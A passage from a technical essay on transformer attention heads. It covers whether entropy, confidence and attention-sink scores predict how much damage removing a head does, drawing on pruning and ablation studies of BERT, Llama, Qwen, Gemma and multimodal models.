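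The sum covers the wrong heads. A removed head contributes nothing to the pruned model, whatever its attention would have been, so only the remaining heads can make the predictions change. If the sum covered those heads instead, the limit would be lowest when the model kept its diffuse heads, which would reverse the advice. Even then, the limit would concern the gap between new and training data rather than the damage from removing a head. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect peaked heads to have larger ablation effects.

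### What entropy adds to a gradient score

*Entropy Meets Importance* mainly proposes the combined score from the previous section, a weighted sum of the gradient score, with weight $\alpha$, and 1 minus the rescaled entropy. Adding entropy raised BERT's average by 0.08 points at 10% removal, 0.73 at 30% and 1.93 at 50% (last two columns of the table).

Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave less regular results. The average changed by +0.42 points at 10% removal, −0.33 at 20%, +0.47 at 30%, +0.02 at 40% and +1.97 at 50%. Almost all of the gain at 50% came from CoLA, which rose by 10.80 points, and SST-2, which tests the sentiment of film reviews and rose by 4.24. Gains and losses on the other six tasks nearly canceled out. The abstract's figure of up to 15.2% also appears to come from CoLA, where the score at 50% removal rose from 59.48 to 68.52 in the main experiment. For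 BERT, entropy helped mainly under heavy pruning and on a minority of tasks.

The gains were more consistent in Llama-2 7B, a language model with 1,024 heads. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and five seeds, adding entropy to the gradient score raised average accuracy by 0.81 to 2.15 points at every pruning level from 10% to 50%. At 50%, adding entropy slightly lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks, though the pruned models were by then not far above guessing. On Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was 56.16% with the gradient score alone and 55.83% with the combined score.

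Some of these gains may come from tuning $\alpha$. A footnote describes choosing it separately for each task and level of pruning, while an appendix describes choosing one value on held-out data and keeping it fixed. Either way, only the combined score had a setting to tune. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the combined and gradient rankings are almost the same, so a well-chosen $\alpha$ should rarely do much worse than the gradient score alone. Trying several rankings and keeping the best can also produce a gain even when the added score is noise. A useful control would mix the gradient score with a random number for each head and tune the weight in the same way.

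Entropy may also have helped indirectly, by spreading the removals over more layers. On CoLA, the gradient score alone removed mostly heads in the lower layers, while the combined score removed heads throughout the model. *Entropy Meets Importance* attributes the wider spread to the information about attention patterns in entropy, but a cap on removals per layer might bring the same benefit.

The study originally added entropy after analyzing a film-review sentence that BERT misclassified following gradient-based pruning. Some of the removed heads had attended strongly to sentiment words, while some of the remaining heads attended to uninformative tokens. This suggests that the pruning may have removed useful heads. But a head can attend to a decisive word without passing on anything the model uses, so the pattern alone doesn't show that removing those heads caused the mistake.

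In the same study, the correlation between entropy and gradient importance across heads ranged from −0.17 to 0.29 over the eight BERT tasks, and from −0.17 to −0.13 over five tasks for Llama-2 7B. Differences in entropy account for at most about 8% of the variation in gradient importance. If the figures use entropy itself, as their label indicates, peaked heads had slightly higher gradient importance in Llama-2 7B on all five tasks, while in BERT the direction varied by task.

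A weak correlation means entropy contains information the gradient score lacks, but that information may be unrelated to importance. The gradient score only estimates the ablation effect, so these correlations can't replace a comparison with measured effects.

### Equal entropy, unequal effects

Gupta and colleagues made such a comparison in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in a table after reading other rows as examples. They studied the 54 heads (three in each of 18 layers) that carry information between the columns of a row. In one of their two tasks, each row held three random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the model had to predict $ab + c$.

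On this task, two heads in the first layer had the same normalized entropy, 0.22. Removing one of them had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, the largest for any head in this part of the model and about five times as large as the next. Removing the other had almost no effect, so entropy could not distinguish the most important head from one that hardly mattered. The large effect held when the sample grew from 64 rows (0.078) to 512 (0.076).

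The lowest reported entropy was also in a different layer from the largest ablation effects. Gupta and colleagues report entropy for five layers, and on both tasks the minimum, 0.21, was in a head in layer 6, counting the first layer as layer 0. The largest ablation effects came from heads in layer 0 on the first task and layer 16 on the second, which required the model to square the sum of 50 numbers.

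Layer 6 did stand out on the first task in a different experiment, activation patching. The researchers ran the model on altered input, replaced one head's output with its output from a run on the original input, and measured how far the prediction recovered. Patching the low-entropy head in layer 6 restored the prediction at least as much as patching any other head, so its output can carry information that the prediction depends on. Removing the head may still have little effect if the same information reaches the prediction by another route.

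The results for diffuse heads partly support the view that peaked heads matter more, but removing a diffuse head was not always harmless. Gupta and colleagues number the heads in each layer 0, 1 and 2. Heads 0 and 1 had entropies above 0.6 in most of the reported layers, and the largest effects of removing them on the first task were 0.015 and 0.016. On the second task, however, the largest effect for head 1 was 0.035, nearly half the largest effect for any head, although its entropy was at least 0.63 in every reported layer.

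These two tasks show that peaked attention isn't enough to make a head important. The Llama 2-7B head from the first section, which concentrated its attention on the first token of Wikipedia text, is another example. But the tasks are artificial and the model was built for tables, so the results can't show how common such exceptions are in language models.

Removing a head doesn't always have a large effect, even when its attention is peaked on a useful token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When a block of random tokens appears twice, this is enough to predict the second copy. The researchers scored each head by how much attention it gave to the correct token while processing the second copy. Heads with high scores must also have high confidence at those positions,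 because the largest attention weight is at least as large as the weight on the correct token. The researchers then mean-ablated the five highest-scoring heads in each model together.

Removing the five heads destroyed as much as 63.7% of the benefit from the repetition in one model, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, the two smallest losses. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* interprets these small losses as compensation by other parts of the model. Five heads with the clearest induction patterns can therefore be almost unnecessary as a group, even though they attend to exactly the right token.

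In four other models, removing the five heads alone did cause damage. The researchers also removed the rest of the larger group these heads belonged to, and then the whole group. The damage from removing the two parts separately added up to much more than the damage from removing them together. One would expect this if the two parts handled successive steps of the same process, because losing either one would spoil the result.

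Entropy and confidence describe each head's attention separately, so they don't directly indicate which other heads can replace that head or rely on it.

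## Why do some heads put most of their attention on the first token or a delimiter?

Many heads have a function that applies only occasionally, but their attention weights must sum to 1 at every position. For example, a head that links direct objects to their verbs has nothing useful to attend to when the current token is a comma. At such positions, many heads put most of their attention on a sink, such as the first token or a delimiter, whose value vector is so small that the head outputs almost nothing.

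### How a sink switches a head off

If $s$ is the sink, the head output splits into two parts:

$$z_i = a_{is} v_s + (1 - a_{is})\,\bar{v}_i$$

Here $\bar{v}_i$ is the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. If $v_s$ is close to zero, the first term is negligible, and attention to the sink scales down the contribution from the other tokens. For example, a weight of 0.95 on the sink reduces $\bar{v}_i$ to a twentieth of its size. Spreading attention evenly would not have this effect, because the average of all the value vectors is usually not zero and changes with the text.

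Suppose a query can see 1,000 tokens, and the head gives 0.95 of its attention to the sink and spreads the rest evenly. Its entropy is 0.54 nats, out of a maximum of 6.91, and its confidence is 0.95. If the sink's value vector has a length of 0.1 and no other value vector is longer than 1, the head's output can't be longer than 0.145. The head looks highly focused but its output is small, like that of the head peaked on BOS in the earlier table.

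A real head can switch between this state and an active one. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS marker. Its attention is peaked in both states, so entropy and confidence hardly distinguish them. Output norm does, because the apostrophe had the longest value vector of the tokens in the paper's example and BOS had the shortest.

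In a model that generates text, the first token can attend only to itself, so a BOS marker has the same value vector on every input. A head that attends only to BOS therefore produces the same output whatever the text, even if that value vector is long. Zero ablation would remove this constant output, but mean ablation would keep it.

### Separators in BERT

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) described this behavior before researchers called it an attention sink. The paper used 1,000 Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens, each with a [CLS] marker at the start and a [SEP] marker after each of its two paragraphs. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to [SEP]. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, the two [SEP] markers would get only 1/64 of it.

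Over 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to the two [SEP] markers. This suggests that [SEP] does not gather a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read. If it did, heads should attend broadly to the paragraph when they process [SEP].

Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to [SEP] as a no-op when its function doesn't apply. One head in layer 8 fits this proposal well. In that head, direct objects put their largest attention weight on the correct verb 86.8% of the time, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

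They also measured the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, where heads attend heavily to [SEP], the gradients for those weights are very small. Slightly changing the weight on [SEP] would therefore barely change the model's output, as one would expect if attending to [SEP] is a no-op.

The gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed. In the running model, any attention that leaves [SEP] must go to other tokens, which may have a much larger effect. The small gradients are therefore evidence that [SEP] contributes little, but they don't show that BERT would work as well if its heads attended elsewhere.

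The gradient also has a simple link to the value vectors:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \cdot v_j$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. A short $v_j$ makes this product small, but so does a $v_j$ in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues settled part of this question by measuring the vectors. They multiplied the length of each token's transformed vector by its attention weight, which gives the size of that token's contribution. By this measure, [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation generally contributed little, despite their large weights.

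Across BERT's vocabulary, more common words tended to have shorter vectors, and separators were an extreme case. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore limits the influence of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors.

### The first token in language models

In models that generate text, the usual sink is the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term while addressing how to save memory in long conversations. A model can keep the keys and values of only the recent tokens, but it performs much worse once the first few tokens are gone. This is probably because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1. If the first token had 0.95 of a head's attention, deleting it multiplies every other weight by 20, and a head that was adding almost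 nothing now produces a full-sized output.

The researchers also trained two 160-million-parameter models, one with a special sink token at the start of every training text. To remain stable over long texts, the ordinary model had to keep several initial tokens, while the other needed only its sink token.

To look for the cause, Gu, Pang and colleagues trained many small models, changing one feature at a time (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024). They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In their standard model, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, and 18.2% of heads had one by the end.

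The meaning of the text had little effect on whether heads formed a first-token sink. In Llama-3-8B, 99.0% of heads had one on ordinary text and 91.2% on random tokens. No heads had one when the input was a single token repeated, since every position then has the same internal vector and the first token doesn't stand out.

Two of their experiments test the no-op explanation. In the first, they gave each head an extra key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73.3% of heads, no head kept one on the first token, and the loss was almost unchanged (3.72 instead of 3.73). In the second, they gave the extra key a fixed value vector with a norm of 20. Only 1.5% of heads used this key as a sink, and 25.9% had their sink on the first token again. This shows that sinks were more likely to form on a key that added little to the head's output.

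In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to 1. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, the figure rose to 30.2%. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unscaled sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 is therefore a major cause of sinks, at least in models of this size.

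### Two accounts of why sinks develop

Guo and colleagues attribute sinks to a feedback loop during training, which they call mutual reinforcement. They studied it in an artificial language where a head is needed only at certain tokens. Most tokens are drawn with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous token, but after a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next token is a copy of the one before the trigger. In a one-layer transformer with a single head, the feed-forward network learned the fixed probabilities and the head learned to copy. The head attended to the token it had to copy when it was at a trigger, and otherwise to BOS, which had the shortest value vector.

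In their account, attention to BOS and the shortness of its value vector each promote the other. The gradients show how such a loop can work. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the head output at position $i$, $s_{is}$ for the query's score on the sink before the softmax, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. If training could adjust the score and the value vector directly, one step would change them by

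$$\Delta s_{is} = \eta\, a_{is}\, g_i \cdot (z_i - v_s), \qquad \Delta v_s = -\eta \sum_i a_{is}\, g_i$$

Suppose that at some position $i$ any output from the head is harmful, so that $g_i$ points in the same direction as $z_i$. The score then rises as long as the sink's value vector is shorter than the current output. As attention concentrates on the sink, the output approaches $v_s$, so the second update shortens $v_s$, and unneeded attention on the sink then does even less harm.

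Guo and colleagues found that the loop ends in a stable phase, in which nearly all queries give BOS the same score. They also saw the value vector shrink and the scores converge during the training of OLMo-7B, a full-size language model. Their theory also predicts how fast the sink's lead over other tokens should grow, but the evidence for this from OLMo was inconclusive.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit how much information mixes across the whole network. Every attention layer mixes information between positions. Over many layers and a long text, this can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. Their mathematical bound on how strongly one token can affect another adds up all the paths between them, multiplying the attention weights along each path. A path through three layers with weights of 0.5 contributes 0.125, whereas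 one with weights of 0.05 contributes 0.000125. A sink shrinks these products by drawing attention away from other tokens.

This account predicts more sinks in models that are larger or trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks at a training length of 128 tokens, but many at longer lengths. They also found that the share of heads giving BOS more than 0.8 of their attention in Llama 3.1 rose from 46.0% in the 8B model to 73.5% in the 70B and 78.3% in the 405B. Gu and colleagues, however, found that sinks clearly increased with size in only one of five model families. They used a lower threshold of 0.3, which nearly every head in Llama-3-8B already passes, so their measure may have had little room to rise.

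A third piece of evidence is less convincing. When the researchers replaced one word in a prompt with a near-synonym, the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without BOS than with it. But deleting BOS can also damage a model in other ways. Deleting it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in one of their own small models, which had been trained with BOS always at the start. If Gemma depends on BOS to a similar degree, this damage may explain part of the wider spread.

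Guo and colleagues attribute a sink to a single head that has nothing useful to add at a given position, and their one-layer model shows that sinks can form without repeated mixing. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks persist because they protect the network as a whole by reducing mixing, which would explain why depth and text length matter. Both could be right if the feedback loop produces sinks and reduced mixing is one of their benefits. The sigmoid experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since a sigmoid head can lower all its weights at once, which both switches it off and reduces mixing. Both explanations also imply that a head adds little at positions where it attends to a sink, so such heads are natural candidates for removal.

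### What is special about the first position

Neither account fully explains why the first token usually becomes the sink. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trace it to the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself, while every later token averages several value vectors, which gives a shorter vector when they point in different directions.

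Their simplified model assumes that every value vector has a length of 1 and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ with a shared direction. The expected squared length of the head output is then

$$\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2) \sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the length are both 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token that attends evenly to 64 positions has an output of length about 0.51. Similarly, in measurements on Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the average length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64.

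The feed-forward networks in the first two layers amplify this difference, giving the first token a very long residual-stream vector that points in nearly the same direction on every text. Each layer rescales its input before computing keys and values, so only the vector's direction affects them, and a long residual-stream vector can produce a short value vector. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B the first token's keys and values are both shorter than those of other tokens. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in almost the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

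Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones. That token became a sink, which is good evidence that being unable to attend to other tokens matters more than being first.

First-token sinks can form without a BOS marker, though some models depend on it. Removing BOS from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the share of heads with a first-token sink from 93.7% to 89.4%, and the share hardly changed from the third layer onward. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral never learned to use the position itself because its attention covers only a window of recent tokens, so the first position is often out of view. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

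### Sinks in other places

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that besides first tokens and delimiters, sinks in language models can be words with little meaning, and sinks in image models can be patches of background.

The location of the attention sink can differ even between models from the same developer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plotted attention patterns from the last eight layers of several models on a programming question. The sink was the first token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but tended to be the second in Qwen2.5-7B. OLMo-2-7B and Llama-2-7B each had two sinks, the second further into the text. The plots cover only one prompt, so we can't tell from them how consistent these locations are.

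Training data can affect which token becomes a sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, 14.1% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2.0% had one on the first. It isn't known whether training data had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

A sink score computed at the first token would miss many idle heads in such models. A second sink can also make a head look much less focused when measured by confidence or entropy. If the head from the 1,000-token example divides its 0.95 equally between two sinks, its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.475 and its entropy rises from 0.54 to 1.20. The upper limit on its output length is still 0.145 if both sinks' value vectors have a length of 0.1. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a head can also be idle without any dominant sink, by spreading its attention over several tokens with very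 short value vectors.

Text length affects the sink score too. Suppose a sink gets 0.95 of a head's attention in a text of 100 tokens, and all the other tokens have equal pre-softmax scores. If the text grows to 3,000 tokens and all scores stay the same, the sink's share drops to 0.39. In Qwen2.5-7B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a few heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on web texts of varied length, but essentially none did on benchmark prompts of about 3,000 tokens. They suggest text length as one reason for the difference.

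Searching every position for sinks avoids assuming where they are, but it requires a carefully chosen threshold. The survey by Su and colleagues describes a rule that adds up the attention each token receives and flags any token whose total is more than $\tau$ times the average. Each query's attention weights sum to 1, so that average is always 1. With the survey's example of $\tau = 1{,}000$, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify, even if it received all the attention. The rule also favors early tokens in models that generate text, because more queries can attend to them. Gu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's total by the number of queries that can attend to it.

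### Models with a built-in way to attend to nothing

Some newer models let heads put attention somewhere other than on a real token. GPT-OSS, for example, has a learned sink that multiplies the ordinary head output by a factor between 0 and 1. A first-token sink with a zero value vector scales the output from the other tokens in the same way, by a factor of $1 - a_{is}$, where $a_{is}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to the sink.

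If the learned sink took over this role completely, the scores would be easier to interpret. The weights on real tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, would show what the head selects, so low entropy or high confidence computed from them would no longer result from attention to a sink. The share of attention going to the learned sink would show how far the head was switched off, and output norm would need no adjustment.

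A learned sink does not always fully replace the first token. The company MiniMax tested a GPT-OSS-style sink in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). The sink drew much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The learned sink also did not consistently improve the model's predictions, so the researchers left it out of their final design.

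This differs from the result of Gu and colleagues, whose extra key completely eliminated sinks on the first token, possibly because the score of an extra key depends on the query. A head can therefore raise that score for the queries where it has nothing useful to add. A GPT-OSS sink has the same score for every query, so the head must instead lower its scores for all the real tokens. The models also differed greatly in size and design, so this explanation remains a guess.

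When a learned sink takes over only part of the attention that would otherwise go to the first token, measures that leave out the learned sink can mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the learned sink, 0.45 to the first token and 0.05 to everything else. Without rescaling, its sink score is 0.45, which understates how idle the head is. If the weights on the text tokens are rescaled to sum to 1, the first token has 0.90 of the attention, and the head looks sharply focused. Adding the learned sink's original share to the first token's gives 0.95, which better measures how little attention is left for the rest of the text.

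Gated attention can turn a head off without changing its attention weights. An extra layer computes a gate from the current token's vector, and the model multiplies the head's output by it. A gate near 0 makes the output close to zero, whichever tokens the head attends to. Peng and colleagues compared models with about a billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. At one learning rate, 54.1% of heads in the ordinary model had a first-token sink, compared with 0.5% in the gated one. The gated model also averaged 54.6% on six language benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary model.

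Peng and colleagues nevertheless argue that forming a first-token sink early in training is beneficial. One of their methods, which makes the first token easier for the model to recognize, raised the share of heads with a sink to 71.3% and had an average score of 54.6%. Another method slightly lowered the share, to 50.6%, but its average score of 53.9% still beat the ordinary model. Across these four models, the number of sinks did not reliably predict performance. A model seems to need some way to switch heads off, but a gate can do this as well as a sink.

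When a gate scales a head's output, the head can focus sharply on a useful word and still write almost nothing. Entropy and confidence don't reflect this because they are computed from the attention pattern before the gate acts. If a gate multiplied the output of the head peaked on A in the earlier table by 0.05, its output norm would fall from 0.922 to 0.046, but its entropy and confidence would stay the same. Of the three scores, only the norm would show the change, and only if it were measured after the gate. A low sink score would also no longer be evidence that the head is active.

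## Can heads that attend to the first token be removed safely?

A head that attends mostly to a sink usually adds little to the residual stream, so removing it should do little harm. Experiments on several text models support this for most, but not all, heads with high sink scores. In a model that also processes video and sound, however, removing heads with similar sink scores had opposite effects.

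### Evidence that removal is usually safe

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) and Qwen3-4B (1,152 heads). They ran each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and measured each head's average attention to the first token. They then removed one head at a time by setting its slice of the output projection to zero, and measured MMLU accuracy again.

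In all three models, removing a head with a high sink score changed accuracy little. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects, and in some cases lowered accuracy. A high score was therefore a good sign that a head could be removed safely, though a low score didn't show that the head was important. Accuracy fell most in Gemma-3-4B, perhaps because it has fewer heads that can compensate for a missing one.

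The pattern was clearest in the deeper layers, where sink scores were high and removing a head had almost no effect on average. It was less consistent in the early layers. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, removing early heads also did little harm, although their sink scores were low. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers had high sink scores, yet removing their heads sometimes lowered accuracy.

This makes it hard to separate the effect of the sink from that of depth. If deep heads matter less for some other reason, the sink score might predict importance only because it tends to be high in deep layers. A fairer test would compare high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer. The plots from Sok and colleagues either show heads from all layers together or average over each layer.

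The researchers also removed many high-scoring heads at once, without retraining the model, and always kept the first and last layers intact. They compared this with Mag-SP, which removes the parts of a model with the smallest weights, and Wanda-SP, which also considers the size of the inputs to those weights. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Intact | Mag-SP | Wanda-SP | Sink score |
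|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 | 54.3 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 67.3 | 51.4 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 | 50.2 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25% | 64.8 | 46.3 | 46.4 | 62.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6 | 54.6 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 | 40.3 | 57.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 64.9 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 60.2 |

Pruning by sink score did best in every row. Performance fell by less than one point at 12.5% pruning and by 2.2 to 4.7 points at 25%.

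Performance fell more on tasks that required the models to write out an answer. At 12.5%, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 66.7% in Gemma-3-12B, but from 86.1% to 31.7% in Qwen3-4B. Wanda-SP did even worse on Qwen3-4B, at 18.8%. However, Wanda-SP beat the sink score on a trivia test in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. It also raised Llama's perplexity less. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At 25%, it rose from 7.71 to 10.75 with Wanda-SP and to 20.55 with the sink score.

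The loss on GSM8K may be large because Sok and colleagues measured attention on MMLU questions, before the model had generated an answer. A head that is idle while the model reads a multiple-choice question may become active when the model works through a calculation.

The study has no comparison with random heads from the same layers, which would show how much of the success comes from depth. In an experiment on whole layers, removing those with the highest average sink scores beat removing the deepest ones in three of the four models, by 2.9 to 15.0 points. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, removing the deepest layers was better, averaging 42.6% compared with 39.0%. The sink score therefore seems to provide information beyond depth in most of these models, but this experiment also removed feed-forward networks, so it is only indirect evidence about heads.

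There is also a limit to how many attention heads can be removed safely. Removing all the heads in 23 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, starting with the highest sink scores, reduced average accuracy to 33.1%, close to guessing.

### Similar sink scores, opposite effects

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, an "omni" model that processes text, video and sound. Their benchmark, AVHBench, tests whether sound misleads the model about what is in a video, and whether the video misleads it about what it hears. They removed heads one at a time and reported these six examples:

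| Head | Sink score | Change on video questions | Change on sound questions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.88% | +0.48% | +1.36% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +0.26% | +0.87% | +1.14% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.62% | +0.09% | +0.70% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.43% | −0.48% | −3.91% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.55% | −0.13% | −2.68% |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.32% | −0.44% | −1.76% |

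The first and fourth heads have almost the same sink score, but removing one improved performance and removing the other reduced it. The head with the highest score in the table was the second most harmful to remove. Yoo and colleagues label the last column "overall", but it is the sum of the two changes (apart from rounding), so the average change is half as large.

Some of the smaller changes could be noise. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and removing a head changes whether 30 of the answers are correct, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ answers, or 0.55 percentage points. Among several hundred heads, the largest gains and losses would reach about 1.6 points by chance. If the six heads come from those with the largest changes in the full set, gains below one point are weak evidence that removal helps.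 The loss of 3.43% is harder to explain by chance.

### Heads that are active only on some inputs

A head with a high average sink score may be idle most of the time but important when it is active. One example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, described in the first section, which attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but is active on code from GitHub. Guo and colleagues chose this head as their example because it was easy to see what activates it, but they found that many others also switch between the two states depending on the text.

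Suppose a similar head has a sink score of 0.95 on prose and 0.20 on code, and that removing it raises the loss by 0.10 on code and not at all on prose. On a dataset that is 95% prose, its average sink score is 0.91 and its average ablation effect is 0.005. The head looks safe to remove by either measure, although a programmer using the model would notice the damage. On a dataset with no code, the measured ablation effect would be zero.

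An ablation test therefore can't correct a misleading sink score if both use the same unrepresentative data. Sok and colleagues used MMLU both to compute sink scores and to test single heads. Their other benchmarks are a better check, and Qwen3-4B's drop in score on GSM8K is what we would expect if some of the removed heads were active mainly in written calculations.

The same problem can arise within a single text. Suppose one head gives the sink 0.78 of its attention at every token, while another gives it all of its attention at 78% of tokens and none at the rest. Both have a sink score of 0.78. If the sink's value vector is zero and the other tokens contribute an average vector of length 1, the first head's output has length 0.22 at every token. The second head's output is zero at 78% of tokens and has length 1 at the other 22%. Both heads therefore have an average output norm of 0.22,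 so neither the sink score nor the average norm shows which head is sometimes fully active.

The six heads in Qwen2.5-Omni give 12% to 34% of their attention to tokens other than the sink. Differences in when and where they use this attention could explain why removing them has such different effects.

### Does the sink itself carry information?

Yoo and colleagues instead propose that the sink's value vector has its own function. A head that gives the sink similar attention at every position adds nearly the same vector everywhere. They describe this as a shared bias that later layers can use.

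To test the idea, they rotated head outputs toward the sink's value vector without changing their length. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised accuracy on four benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while rotating toward the value vector of a random token lowered accuracy on all four. On one benchmark, accuracy was 40.2% without rotation, 40.9% with rotation toward the sink and 36.6% with rotation toward a random text token. The improvement therefore depends on the sink's direction, though the gains are small. In the 7-billion-parameter version, rotating toward the sink raised accuracy on two benchmarks and slightly lowered it on the other two.

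A vector can be useful to the model without containing information about the input. The sink in Qwen2.5-Omni is usually the third token, which can attend only to itself and the two tokens before it. If every prompt begins with the same three tokens, the sink's value vector is always the same. Mean ablation would keep most of this constant contribution. Applying it to the six heads in the table would therefore help show whether the effect of removing them came from losing the constant vector or from losing the information they took from other tokens.

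Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, measured how much the first token's internal vector varies between inputs. The vector was nearly the same on every input in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which process images and text. This is expected because the first token can attend only to itself.

The researchers then lifted this restriction in a single layer, letting the first token attend to the whole prompt. The token's vector contained enough information to identify which of 500 prompts it came from. At the best layer, the match was correct 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

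With the same step-by-step prompting, the change also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four image benchmarks from 77.3% to 78.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's average on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 60.9%. The researchers chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, which they left out of the final test.

Zhu and colleagues didn't remove any heads, so their results don't show that sink heads are necessary in an ordinary model. The results do suggest that later layers can use any information stored at the first token. A head that only retrieves a constant in the ordinary model might therefore retrieve useful information in the modified one. Sink scores from the ordinary model would then be poor predictors of which heads can be removed safely from the modified model.

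### Can training put an idle head to use?

Schallon (2026) argues in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* that sink heads are dormant rather than redundant. The paper studies BLOOM, a family of language models that represent position with ALiBi. ALiBi lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the query, at a rate that differs between heads. In the four BLOOM models tested, 31% to 44% of heads gave most of their attention to the first token.

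Schallon attributes this to the steepest distance penalties, but the paper's own figures show that the affected heads have the mildest ones. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens is 70.7 for the first head in each layer, which is usually unaffected, and 0.39 for the last head, which is among those most often affected. A simpler explanation is that a steep penalty stops a head from attending to the first token once that token is far away, so only heads with mild penalties can use the first token as a sink.

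To revive the idle heads in this model, Schallon replaced their query, key and value weights with random ones, set their output weights to zero and trained only those heads. The number of heads that Schallon classifies as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity on the training text fell from 16.99 to 15.10, but on 12 unrelated prompts it rose from 21.45 to 28.76.

A second version trained on ordinary web text showed a similar pattern. Its perplexity fell from 32.42 to 29.30 on new web text but rose to 29.59 on the 12 prompts. The revived heads may have helped the model specialize in its new training data, but they did not improve it in general.

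Some of the improvement may also come from extra training. Schallon repeated the procedure with 18 more heads, 14 of which were already healthy, and training perplexity briefly fell further, to 12.70. A useful control would train the same number of parameters elsewhere in the model and leave the sink heads unchanged.

Schallon accepts that removing sink heads does little immediate damage, so the paper does not contradict Sok and colleagues. But a head that is safe to remove from a finished model may still be useful if the model is trained further. This matters mainly to people who plan to keep training after pruning.

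### Removing a head is different from removing the sink

Three interventions are easy to confuse. Removing a sink head deletes that head's output. Removing the sink token from the context deletes its key and value, so no head can attend to it. Blocking attention to the sink token leaves it in the context but stops some or all heads from attending to it.

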